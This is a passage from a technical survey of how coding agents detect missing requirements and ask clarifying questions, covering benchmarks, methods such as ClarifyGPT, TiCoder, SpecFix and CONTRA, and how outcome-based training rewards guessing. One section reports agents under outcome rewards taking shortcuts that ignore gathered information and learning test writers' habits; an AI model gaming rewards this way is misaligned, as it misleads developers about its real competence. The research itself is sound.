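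GPT-5.5 obtained 73.7% of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 obtained 69.6%, but Opus passed slightly more of the test cases, 38.2% compared with 37.2%. The test-case rates include cases passed by programs that only partly worked. No model passed every test case on more than 13 of the 480 projects.

More questions helped only up to a point. On 50 smaller projects, GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of cases when it could ask 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. The agent learned more requirements with 24 questions than with 16, but its pass rate did not improve, and the drop is small enough to be noise.

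The form of the information also mattered. When Peng and colleagues attached every hidden requirement to the short request as a list of questions and answers, four of the six models still did better with the original specification. After asking its questions, an agent should therefore probably rewrite the answers as one coherent document and ask the user to check it before building anything.

The largest improvement came from examples the agent could run. When Peng and colleagues put files of sample inputs and expected outputs in GLM-5.1's workspace, its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although its questions uncovered slightly fewer of the hidden requirements. They attribute the improvement to the agent being able to test its program immediately. Some of it may also come from extra information, because without the files the agent had an example only if it had asked for one. Either way,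 an agent should ask the user for a sample input and the expected result, then save them as a test.

### How the length of a session changes the ranking

Agents that do best on the first attempt don't necessarily do best over a longer session. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks with up to eight turns. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most in one turn, 31.9%. GPT-6 Astra had solved the most by the eighth, 81.9%, and Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between. The simulated user chooses its feedback partly from the results of the hidden tests, so real users would probably help less.

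The scoring in *UserSWE* also penalizes questions less than failed attempts. An agent that solves a task using $k$ of its eight turns scores $(9-k)/8$, and a turn without code edits counts as half a turn. An agent that asks a question and then fixes the bug scores 0.94, while one that guesses wrong and fixes it on the second attempt scores 0.88.

The best agent may also depend on who is using it. When Kim and colleagues replayed recorded sessions for *SWE-WhatIf*, which of five models ranked first depended on how users specified and developed their requests. Of 16 developers who saw replays of their own sessions, 14 changed their ranking of the agents. *SWE-Journey* (2026) argues that current multi-turn benchmarks are too short. In *SWE-INTERACT*, for instance, the user sent about seven messages per attempt. Sessions this short provide little evidence about projects that last for weeks.

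## Detecting that something is missing

An agent can ask only about a gap it has noticed, and asking a model directly whether a request is clear works badly. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) told three models to find the ambiguous descriptions among the same 164 HumanEval exercises and rewrite them using the most likely reading. Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote 15% and GPT-4o rewrote 63%. All three then wrote slightly worse code than they had from the original descriptions.

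Most of the methods in this section have the model write several programs for one request and look for differences in what those programs do. None of these methods requires training.

### Sampling programs and comparing them

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, introduced the best-known version of this idea:

1. The model writes a few test inputs for the requested function. A simple program then produces many variations, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
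2. The model writes several programs from the same request, at a setting that makes its output vary.
3. ClarifyGPT runs every program on every input and groups the programs whose outputs all match. If there is only one group, it returns one of the programs and asks nothing.
4. If there are several groups, the model compares one program from each, works out which part of the request led to the differences and writes questions about it.
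5. ClarifyGPT adds the questions and the user's answers to the description, and the model writes the final program.

Take a request to find the shared elements of two lists, an example from *Intent Formalization* (2026). Suppose the model writes ten programs, and they behave in three ways:

| What the program does | [1, 2] and [2, 3] | [1, 2, 2] and [2, 3] | [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
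| Returns each shared value once (6 programs) | [2] | [2] | [2] |
| Keeps every item of the first list that is also in the second (3 programs) | [2] | [2, 2] | [2, 2] |
| Pairs off the duplicates (1 program) | [2] | [2] | [2, 2] |

If ClarifyGPT ran the ten programs on only the first pair of lists, it would put them all in one group and ask nothing. The other two pairs split the programs into different groups, so the model can ask how often a repeated value should appear in the result. If the user answers "once", ClarifyGPT adds that to the description, and the next program should return [2] for all three inputs.

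Comparing programs can reduce the number of questions a tool asks. For a request to sort a list, ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks about every request, asked five questions, including which programming language to use, although the request already contained a Python function header.

ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 MBPP exercises and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered them, and GPT-4's success rate across all 427 exercises rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. That is about 42 more exercises solved, or one for every nine or ten questions. The participants had an advantage over ordinary users because their questionnaires included each exercise's unit tests. But the success rate still rose by 8.7 points when Mu and colleagues scored the programs with about 100 tests per exercise instead of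 three, so the answers must have conveyed more than the expected output of a few tests.

The improvement depended heavily on the prompts. With three worked examples in each prompt, GPT-4's average over four sets of tests rose from 68.0% to 75.7%. Without any, it reached only 68.6%. Anyone who reuses the method should therefore expect to write some examples of good questions. (ClarifyCoder later used the same procedure to generate training data.)

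### Showing the user a test

A user may find it easier to judge an example than to answer a question about edge cases. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) presents TiCoder, a tool that shows the user one candidate test at a time. The user answers "yes" if the test matches what they want, "no" if it doesn't, and "undefined" if the question makes no sense, as with the square root of −4. TiCoder then discards every program that fails a test the user accepted or passes one the user rejected.

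TiCoder chooses the test that divides the remaining programs most evenly, since that test will remove many of them whatever the user answers. If $G^+$ programs pass a test and $G^-$ fail it, the test's score is

$$s = \frac{\min(G^+, G^-)}{\max(G^+, G^-)}$$

In the example above, four programs would pass a test that expects [2, 2] from the last pair of lists and six would fail it, for a score of 0.67. An answer of "no" to that test would leave only the six programs that return each value once. All ten programs pass a test that expects [2] from the first pair, so that test scores 0.

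Lahiri and colleagues tested this with Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's current coding agent. Codex wrote 100 programs and 50 tests for each exercise. The researchers used the original solution to answer in place of a user, so the answers were always right.

| Correct first suggestion | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, an average sample | 48.2% | 30.5% |
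| Codex, sampling with no randomness | 61.6% | 44.0% |
| CodeT, which ranks programs with generated tests and no user | 63.7% | 58.5% |
| TiCoder, one answer | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| TiCoder, five answers | 85.9% | 84.5% |

The paper's headline result is that TiCoder, given a single answer, scored 22 points higher on MBPP than an average sample. With that one answer, it scored 7 points higher than CodeT on MBPP and slightly lower than CodeT on HumanEval. With five answers, the gains are large whichever baseline is used.

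Real users also have to decide whether a test is right, and they can get it wrong. *Intent Formalization* describes a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and reported less mental effort. The study was small, but it suggests that people can answer such questions. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a variant in which a user who rejects a test can also supply the correct output, which gives the agent much more information than a plain "no".

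### Repairing the description instead of asking

Sometimes the request already contains the answer in an example that the model has overlooked. Jia and colleagues' system, SpecFix, uses such examples to rewrite the description without involving the user. It samples 20 programs and groups them by behaviour, then measures how widely they are spread with semantic entropy:

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

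Here $p_c$ is the share of programs in group $c$. The ten programs in the table of shared elements have an entropy of about 0.90, using natural logarithms, while ten programs that all behaved alike would have an entropy of 0. SpecFix also measures example consistency, the average share of the description's examples that the programs satisfy.

If any groups satisfy every example, SpecFix selects the largest of them. Otherwise, the model repairs a program from the largest group until it fits the examples. The model then compares the selected program with the rejected ones and makes the smallest change to the description that allows the selected behaviour and rules out the rest.

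In one description, the function had to delete "repeating" connections from a graph, which could mean every connection that appears more than once or only the extra copies. The example in the description clearly required the first reading, but all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 followed the second. SpecFix added an instruction to keep only connections that appear exactly once, and the model then wrote correct programs.

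Across three models, SpecFix changed 24% of the descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP and raised the overall success rate by 4.3 points. Descriptions repaired by one model also improved the other models' performance by 9.6% on average, so the problem was often in the description rather than specific to one model.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, reducing entropy alone raised the success rate by 0.9%, increasing example consistency alone raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. This makes sense because lowering entropy only makes the model more consistent, and it may become consistently wrong. Without an example, SpecFix can rely only on the model's most common reading, so it writes a guess into the requirements.

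As printed, SpecFix's algorithm accepts a rewrite only if entropy falls. That is impossible in the graph example, where all the programs already agreed and entropy was 0, so an implementation should presumably also accept rewrites that leave entropy unchanged.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

ClarifyGPT works only if an incomplete request leads the model to write programs that differ. If all ten programs for finding the shared elements had returned each value once, ClarifyGPT would not have asked a question, even if the user wanted the duplicates. This semantic collapse happened in MBPP/294, the exercise with the mixed list.

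Richter and Papadakis measured how often ten samples all behave alike and are all wrong. With the tasks as published, this happened for GPT-4.1-mini on 11.1% of MBPP, 3.0% of HumanEval and 32.4% of LiveCodeBench. On versions of MBPP that researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the rate ranged from 23% to 55%, depending on the model and the type of defect.

These rates can also include cases where a model makes the same programming mistake every time, not just cases where requirements are missing. Making the LiveCodeBench problems vaguer didn't increase collapse, so most of the 32.4% probably comes from hard problems that the model consistently gets wrong, which asking the user wouldn't fix. The large increase on MBPP is much stronger evidence that models overlook missing requirements.

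An obvious response is to take more samples. Suppose that the model would depart from the behaviour seen so far with probability $\epsilon$ on each attempt. The chance that $k$ independent samples all miss this other behaviour is $(1-\epsilon)^k$. To keep that chance at or below $\delta$, the number of samples has to be at least

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\epsilon)} \right\rceil$$

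where the brackets mean rounding up. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives $2.996/0.105 = 28.4$, or 29 samples. If 29 programs all behave alike, one can be 95% confident that any other behaviour has at most a 10% chance of appearing in the next one. Ten matching samples, the number in Richter and Papadakis's main experiments, rule out only behaviours with a chance above about 26%.

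Lowering $\epsilon$ to 1% takes about 300 samples per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost more than $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks in their experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten samples per task. Sampling can stop as soon as a second behaviour appears, so only requests where all samples behave the same way, including all the clear ones, incur the full cost.

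More samples also cause more false alarms. If each program has a 5% chance of containing a bug that the test inputs expose, ten programs written from a clear request will disagree about 40% of the time, and 25 programs about 72% of the time. ClarifyGPT asks whenever the programs disagree. A builder could ignore groups of fewer than two or three programs, but that would also hide readings that the model rarely produces.

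Even unlimited sampling would not reveal an assumption that the model always makes. The bound describes what the model is likely to write next, not what the user wants. If every program the model wrote for MBPP/294 returned the largest number, a million of them would show that the model interprets the task only one way, but would provide no evidence that the user intends that interpretation.

### How much slips past the questions

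To measure the effect on clarification, Richter and Papadakis ran ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user who had the intended solution. The model could keep asking until all its samples agreed. The gap closed in this table follows from their success rates:

| Altered tasks | Solved without questions | Solved after questions | Solved with the original text | Gap closed | Wrong with no question asked |
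|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 38% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 43% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% | 4% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 91% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 41% | 31.9% |

Asking helped on every set, but 11% to 49.7% of tasks got a wrong answer with no question asked. The HumanEval result is the most encouraging, although its task descriptions include sample inputs and outputs that make up for some of the missing text. The whole gap on LiveCodeBench is only 2.9 points, so the 41% means little.

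The model can also ask about the wrong thing, because its questions come from differences between its own programs. If two programs share the same basic misunderstanding but treat an empty list differently, the model will ask about empty lists. Once the user answers, the programs behave the same way, but the misunderstanding remains.

Richter and Papadakis also report that harmful collapse increased during the conversations, from 23.0% to 48.7% on the ambiguous MBPP tasks. Much of this increase comes from how collapse is defined, not from questions making matters worse. A conversation ends when all the samples agree, so every task still unsolved at that point counts as a collapse. The model solved 51.3% of the tasks, and the 48.7% is the remainder.

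### A separate agent to look for gaps

An agent writing code may not question its own assumptions. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) therefore had one agent look for missing information and another write the code. They tested this on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, using OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, and a standard single agent solved 61.2%.

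Edwards and Schuster report that this closed the gap with agents that had the full instructions, and that the pair asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones. It is the only method in this section with a result on repository tasks, so it matters most to someone building a coding agent. But some of the 8.2-point gain may come from having a second agent look at each task rather than from better questions. King and Flanigan's checklist helped most models without a second agent.

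The second agent is still a language model reading the same request, so if it makes the same assumption as the coding agent, neither will ask. Splitting the roles should help most when the coding agent would have recognised the gap if it had looked, but was working on the code instead.

### Checking whether an answer would change the program

A model can also look for gaps by writing the questions first and the programs afterwards. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this order so that finding a second interpretation of the request doesn't depend on chance.

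The model lists as many questions about the request as it can, over several rounds, and writes two plausible answers to each. It then drops any question that doesn't concern the program's required behaviour or that the request already answers. To drop a question as already answered, it has to cite the words in the request that answer it.

For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and CONTRA runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs in a set agree on it, which reduces the effect of a bug in any one program. CONTRA keeps the question if the two sets give different outputs on at least one input.

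For the shared elements, the question might be how often a repeated value should appear, with the answers "once" and "as often as in both lists". On [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], programs written for the first answer return [2] and those written for the second return [2, 2], so CONTRA keeps the question. It would keep the question even if the model always returned each value once when given no answer. CONTRA would drop a question about whether to use a loop or a built-in function, because the outputs would be the same either way.

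The model then picks from the questions that passed, one at a time. It reconsiders the rest after every answer and may ask at most five. Fang and colleagues tested this on *ClarifyCodeBench*, using its incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones, and compared it with the other approaches. The figures are averages over four models:

| Method | Relevant questions (precision) | Missing details found (recall) | F1 |
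|---|---|---|---|
| One model told to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| *Ask or Assume?* | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA did best on all three measures, but it still missed 62% of the details. More than half of its questions didn't match any missing detail on the benchmark's list, although some of them may have been reasonable. These measures score the questions, so they don't show how many more programs would be correct.

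ClarifyGPT's precision may be low because bugs can look like different readings of a request. Its recall varied with the model, from 37% with GPT-5-mini to 18% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini found 32% of the missing details when it was just told to ask or write code. Perhaps Gemini's programs agree with each other more often, which would leave ClarifyGPT with fewer differences to ask about. If so, sampling may become less useful as models become more consistent.

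The separate agent added only two points of F1 over a single model here, much less than its improvement on SWE-bench Verified would suggest. The two results measure different things, and a contest problem has no repository for a second agent to examine.

With GPT-5-mini, checking whether the request already answered a question helped more than running the programs. Leaving out the check for existing answers lowered precision from 36.2% to 26.5% and also lowered recall. Leaving out the program check lowered precision to 28.0% but raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9%, because that check also discards some good questions. The check for existing answers requires no code, so it is a sensible place to start for anyone who can't run six programs per question.

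### Which gaps each method can detect

| Method | Gaps it can detect | Gaps it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ClarifyGPT | Choices on which the model's own programs differ | Any assumption that all the samples share |
| TiCoder | Any wrong output in a test that the user sees, even if every program gives it | Behaviour that no test shows |
| SpecFix | Conflicts between the programs and an example in the request | Anything the examples don't cover |
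| CONTRA | Choices that the model thinks to question and that change a function's output | Choices it never thinks of, or that change no output on the test inputs |
| *Ask or Assume?* | Gaps that the second agent notices, including ones that don't affect a function's output | Assumptions that both agents share |

All these methods except the separate agent run small functions and compare what they return. If a user asks for a faster export without giving a target speed, every version of the code may produce the same file, so comparing outputs won't reveal the gap. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that ClarifyGPT is unsuitable for functions with complex inputs, such as images or files, and for some code that returns no value. Many changes to a real repository fall into one of these groups. Sampling whole attempts is also expensive. Based on the costs in *SWE-INTERACT*, ten attempts would cost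 roughly $25 to $50 before the agent asked its first question.

Methods that rely only on the model's own judgment have the most trouble with semantic collapse. SpecFix can correct it when the request contains a suitable example, and TiCoder can expose it because the user sees a result. If every program for MBPP/294 returns 7.5, no test will distinguish them and every test will score 0, but TiCoder can still show the user a test. A user who wanted the largest integer would reject 7.5, and TiCoder would discard all the programs. Losing every program is a clear sign that the model misread the request.

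A coding agent could use this approach to find gaps it doesn't suspect. Even when its samples agree, it can show the user one result on an unusual input before building further. This takes the user a few seconds, but it works only if the agent happens to choose an input that exposes the misunderstanding. With a list of whole numbers, the code would have returned the right answer and the user would not have noticed the problem.

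## Why rewarding passed tests can teach guessing

An agent that can detect a gap in a request will still guess if its training has rewarded guessing more than asking. Rewards based on test results can have this effect, and they are the usual choice for code. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) finds that methods for training models to turn descriptions into programs all use rewards that depend on whether the program works, and recommends this kind of reward wherever tests exist.

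In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, the coding agent has only one tool, which runs shell commands. It can use the tool hundreds of times, and then receives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. *Maco-RL* (2026) applies the same rule to tasks that add a feature without breaking existing behaviour. This rule works well when the request is complete, but when details are missing, its effect depends on whether anyone can answer the agent's questions.

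### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose a request lacks a detail, and a model trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at it. Two attempts ask for the detail and six guess, and three of the guesses are right. If nobody answers, the attempts that ask end without an edit and score 0. If a user answers, assume that both go on to pass. The table shows how far each kind of attempt then lies above or below the group's average reward:

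| | Nobody answers | A user answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Average reward | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Asking | −0.375 | +0.375 |
| Guessing, on average | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| A guess that passes | +0.625 | +0.375 |
| A guess that fails | −0.375 | −0.625 |

When nobody can answer questions, training makes asking less likely and, on average, makes guessing more likely. The same reward has the opposite effects when a user can answer. GRPO also divides these differences by the standard deviation, which is 0.48 in both groups. This roughly doubles each difference without changing its sign.

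More generally, let a share $a$ of the attempts ask and succeed with probability $q$, while the rest guess and succeed with probability $p$. The average differences are then

$$A_{\text{ask}} = (1-a)(q-p), \qquad A_{\text{guess}} = -a(q-p)$$

Asking raises the expected reward whenever $q$ is greater than $p$, which is the earlier rule for when to ask with the penalty for a question set to zero. So the reward has no built-in bias against questions. Agents learn to guess largely because nobody in the training environment answers questions, so asking cannot raise the reward.

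In a study of which missing details matter most, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that removing details from GitHub issues lowered an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. At those rates, if the agent asked in a quarter of its attempts and the answers restored all the missing details, asking would have an average advantage of +0.15 and guessing −0.05. If asking ended the attempt without an answer, asking would have an average advantage of −0.18 and guessing +0.06.

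If the system instead responds to a question by saying that nobody is available, and the agent carries on, $q$ is about the same as $p$, so the reward barely changes how often the agent asks. This automatic reply would do less harm than ending the run, but it wouldn't teach the agent to ask.

### Questions the model never tries

Adding a user doesn't help if the model never asks that user anything, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that occurs in the rollouts. For a model that simply chooses between asking and guessing, the expected push towards asking is proportional to

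$$a(1-a)(q-p)$$

When the model asks in 25% of its attempts, $a(1-a)$ is about 0.19. At 1%, it is about 0.01, so the push is about 19 times weaker. If the model never asks, there is no push, however useful the answers would be.

A model that asks a question in 1% of its attempts has an 8% chance of asking at least once in a group of eight attempts, and a 47% chance in a group of 64. If training without a user teaches a model not to ask, the problem can therefore persist once a user is added, because the model will produce few questions to learn from. Developers can address this by training the model on example questions first, or by prompting it to ask.

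### Learning the test writer's habits

If a hidden test enforces a choice that the request doesn't mention, training also teaches the model which choice to make, by making guesses that pass more likely and those that fail less likely. Even when a user is available, a lucky guess in the example gets the same credit (+0.375) as a question that led to the right code.

In MBPP/294, the exercise with the mixed list, the tests accept only the largest integer. If one attempt in eight happened to return that integer, its reward would be 0.875 above the group's average, and the other seven would be 0.125 below it. Enough updates like this would cause semantic collapse, and the model would return the largest integer every time. It would pass the exercise, but it would probably give the wrong function to most people who ask for the maximum of such a list.

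Such habits are more useful in a real repository. The scikit-learn developers chose to warn users before removing a setting, and an agent that has learned this custom will guess better on similar issues. But as guesses improve, the reward gives the agent less reason to ask. In the example with a user, raising the success rate of guesses from 50% to 90% lowers the average advantage of asking from 0.375 to 0.075. Asking less is reasonable if future users want what the test writers wanted. But the agent may make the same guess for a team with different conventions without asking, and the training results would not show this.

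However, the agent can find some unstated requirements in the project instead of guessing. Rewarding passed tests encourages it to look for them, because finding them makes it more likely to succeed without asking the user. Liu and colleagues' conversion system turns complete tasks into ones with gaps the agent can discover, and they suggest using it to produce training tasks as well as test cases. An outcome reward on such tasks would favour investigating the project, which users would often prefer.

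### Removing vague tasks from the training set

Developers have good reason to remove vague tasks from a training set. A test that enforces an unstated detail may fail good work, and the model then learns from a misleading score.

But if every remaining request is complete, an answer adds nothing and $q$ equals $p$. Asking then has no average advantage, even if a helpful user is present throughout training. The filter could affect many tasks. For instance, Oliva and colleagues' automatic labeller would remove 22% of 644 SWE-Gym issues.

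A filter that removes tasks the agent never solves can have a similar effect. Suppose every guess at a missing detail fails and every attempt that asks succeeds. If two of eight attempts ask, asking has an advantage of +0.75, the largest possible in that group. But if the developer screened tasks by running the agent without a user to answer questions, all eight attempts would fail, and the filter would discard the tasks from which the agent could learn most about asking.

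A developer could instead keep these tasks and add a simulated user who has the missing details. The developer would still have to remove issues that require something no user could have known, such as the exact wording of a future warning.

### When questions cost nothing

When a user is available to answer questions, an outcome reward has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't discourage needless ones. If a request is complete, asking doesn't change the success rate, so on average the reward favors neither asking nor not asking. A model that can't tell complete requests from incomplete ones would do best by asking about all of them. If 13% of requests were incomplete and an answer raised the success rate on those by 50 percentage points, asking every time would raise the overall success rate by 6.5 points, but most of the questions would waste the user's time.

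Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of over-asking in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model, to identify the functions that need changing to resolve a GitHub issue. The agent usually received a shortened issue, averaging 11 words instead of 194, and could question a simulated user who had the full text. When the reward had no bonus or penalty for question quality, the agent asked an average of 4.65 questions, and only 51% of them were good. With a penalty for burdensome questions, it asked an average of 0.81.

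The task reward alone may not explain the 4.65. Sun and colleagues also rewarded the agent for following users' preferences about being asked questions, and one of those preferences was for at least three questions. If they kept that reward in this comparison, it would account for some of the extra questions.

They also trained a version on task success alone and compared it with the untrained model and with their full method:

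| Reward during training | Functions identified (F1) | Sessions with low user effort | Sessions that followed the user's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.6% | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task success only | 56.8% | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task success, low user effort and preferences | 56.3% | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on task success improved the agent's work as much as the full method did, but Sun and colleagues report that this version's behaviour towards users gradually got worse during training. Its score for following preferences clearly fell, by nearly 12 points. Its score for low-effort sessions fell by only about one point, and it rose by two points on a second task, answering questions by searching documents.

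The effort score counts a session as low-effort only if the user could answer every question from the full issue. If the agent gives a wrong answer without asking anything, the session counts as high-effort. The agent got much better at identifying functions, so wrong answers without a question should have become rarer and the score should have risen. It didn't, which suggests that the agent's questions became more burdensome. This fits another of the paper's results, in which an agent trained without the effort reward asked more and more questions that the full issue couldn't answer.

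The experiment is therefore better evidence that an outcome reward can produce bad questions than that it stops agents from asking, as one would expect with a user present. Sun and colleagues also trained an agent on the shortened issues without a user, and it reached an F1 of 44.1%, about 12 points lower than the agent trained with a user and the full set of rewards. The gap shows how much the missing details mattered, but not whether training changed the agent's willingness to ask, because it had no opportunity to do so.

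### Whether training makes a silent model ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) measured this more directly in question answering. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables. For example, a user might ask for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. The right response is to ask which year the user means.

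The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions, but it still asked none for the ambiguous queries in the test set. They then used reinforcement learning with a simulated user who knew the intended question. When they rewarded only the final answer, the model asked clarifying questions for 8.7% of ambiguous queries and 3.5% of clear ones. When they added rewards based on the decision to ask and the value of each question, it asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous queries.

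With a user present, the outcome reward moved the model towards asking, as the derivation predicts, but only slightly. This is probably largely because the model rarely asked questions at first. Li and colleagues used five rollouts per query, and only 16% of the training and test queries were ambiguous, so few groups of rollouts must have contained a useful question. The model presumably asked occasionally during training, or there would have been nothing to reinforce. The comparison relies on one training run per version, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 8.7% and 87.3%.

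The evidence that rewarding passed tests discourages questions is weaker for coding agents. In the *Ambig-SWE* experiments, Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question when it had the choice. It also made redundant searches for files, which suggested to Vijayvargiya and colleagues that it was following a fixed procedure for SWE-bench-style issues. Heavy training on such issues with no user present could produce both habits. But the experiments didn't vary the model's training, so they only suggest that training kept it from asking. A model can evidently be good at passing tests and still be willing to ask, since Claude Sonnet 4 performs about as well as Qwen on SWE-bench but asked about most of the incomplete issues when strongly prompted to.

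A decisive experiment would train copies of one coding agent on the same hidden tests, some with a user to ask and some without, and then count the questions they ask about complete and incomplete requests. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran this experiment.

### Giving credit over a long conversation

Including a user in the training environment makes asking worthwhile only if the agent can use the answers. In the earlier example of eight attempts with a user, if one of the two askers gets its answer but then makes a coding mistake, only four attempts pass and the average reward is 0.5. Asking then has no average advantage over guessing. The failed attempt's reward is 0.5 below the average, the same as for a wrong guess, even though its question was useful.

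This can trap an agent in a cycle where it uses answers badly, so it doesn't learn to ask good questions, and its poor questions give it little chance to learn to use answers. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes this pattern in agents that have to gather information over several steps. With outcome rewards, the agents sometimes appeared to improve by taking shortcuts that made little use of the information, while drifting towards actions that revealed little. A rising success rate during training therefore doesn't prove that an agent is learning to ask.

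*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2025) studies this problem on programming tasks. The agent must write a Python function of up to 50 lines from only a general description and the function's header. A simulated collaborator can see the reference code and answers the agent's questions in words, without writing code. After at most ten rounds, the agent submits its function and earns 1 if it passes all ten hidden tests, or 0 otherwise.

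Scoring only that final result leaves open which of the ten rounds made the difference. SWEET-RL uses a second model, called a critic, to score each turn. During training, the critic sees the reference solution $c$, which the agent never sees. Zhou and colleagues train it on pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a higher final reward ($+$) than the other ($-$), by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_t A(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta\sum_t A(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\right)$$

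Here $A$ is the critic's score for a turn, $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is what the agent does next, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two conversations' total scores into a probability. Training teaches the critic to score turns so that the better conversation gets the higher total. The agent then produces 16 replies at each turn, the critic ranks them, and training makes replies from the top half more likely than those from the bottom half.

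The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much difference this makes:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No conversation | 6.9% |
| Conversation, no further training | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Learning from pairs of whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Before any training, talking to the collaborator more than tripled the success rate, so asking could clearly help here. Training on outcomes then added 12 points when it compared whole conversations, or 18 points when it used the critic. The trained 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o, with both solving 40.4% of tasks after a conversation.

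The critic helped only when it had access to the reference solution. Without that access, the agent did worse than one trained on whole conversations with no critic. This makes sense because it is hard to judge whether a question was worth asking without knowing what the user wanted. A general-purpose model acting as judge also had the reference solution, but its choices improved results only a little. Zhou and colleagues found that the length and format of a reply easily distracted it.

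The method also needs a lot of data. With 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL did worse than comparing whole conversations, and it did better only when trained on more. Developers can generate thousands of simulated conversations with known solutions, but they would struggle to collect as many from real clients.

These results show that outcome rewards can improve collaboration when a user is present, but Zhou and colleagues measured only the finished code, not whether the agent asked more or better questions. They also trained on recorded conversations in which a model had already worked with a collaborator, so the agent didn't have to discover asking by chance. The problem is harder for an agent that starts out asking no questions and has to find useful ones in its own rollouts.

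### Labels that judge a single reply

Training on human preference labels may discourage questions for a similar reason. Annotators usually compare possible next replies to a conversation and choose the one they prefer. A complete answer can look more helpful than a question because annotators don't see what the model would do after the user replied. The question then gets no credit for the better answer it might lead to, just as it gets no credit from tests when nobody answers it.

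Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this is why models so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request. When asked about "football", for instance, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed the user meant a particular sport. The researchers present this explanation as speculation and didn't test whether human annotators prefer answers that make such assumptions.

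They did test a different way of labelling. A simulated user answers each clarifying question, the model gives its final answer, and the label depends on whether that answer is what the user wanted. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions. The table compares three versions of a model that always asks, using its F1 score on general-knowledge questions:

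| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions only | 25.9% | 31.5% | 28.8% |
| Then preferences for single replies | 28.3% | 30.9% | 29.5% |
| Then preferences based on the final answer | 32.8% | 36.5% | 33.9% |

Judging questions by the final answer raised the score by 5 to 7 points. Preferences for single replies made little difference to two of the models and raised the third's score by 2.4 points. But the methods differed in more than whether they looked ahead. The single-reply preferences came from a general reward model trained on all sorts of conversations, while the final-answer labels used known correct answers to the same kind of question as the test. Some of the improvement probably comes from that more relevant information.

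Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly. After learning from example questions and answers, the Llama 2 version asked for clarification on about 12% of queries. Further training on the results of whole conversations raised this to 56%, but the model was only a little better than chance at choosing when to ask. Its choices agreed with human labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. It did somewhat better at identifying clear queries that it could already answer correctly, scoring 61.9% against 55.4% for random choices.

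## Training on example questions and preferred replies

Reinforcement learning can't reward questions that a model never asks, so developers often first fine-tune the model on incomplete requests paired with good clarifying questions. Writing these pairs by hand is slow, so a language model usually writes them.

### ClarifyCoder

Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyCoder*, made 29,896 pairs from APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems from sites such as Codeforces:

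1. Google's model Gemini rewrote each problem in three ways. One version allowed several readings, one lacked a key concept or condition, and one contained conflicting statements.
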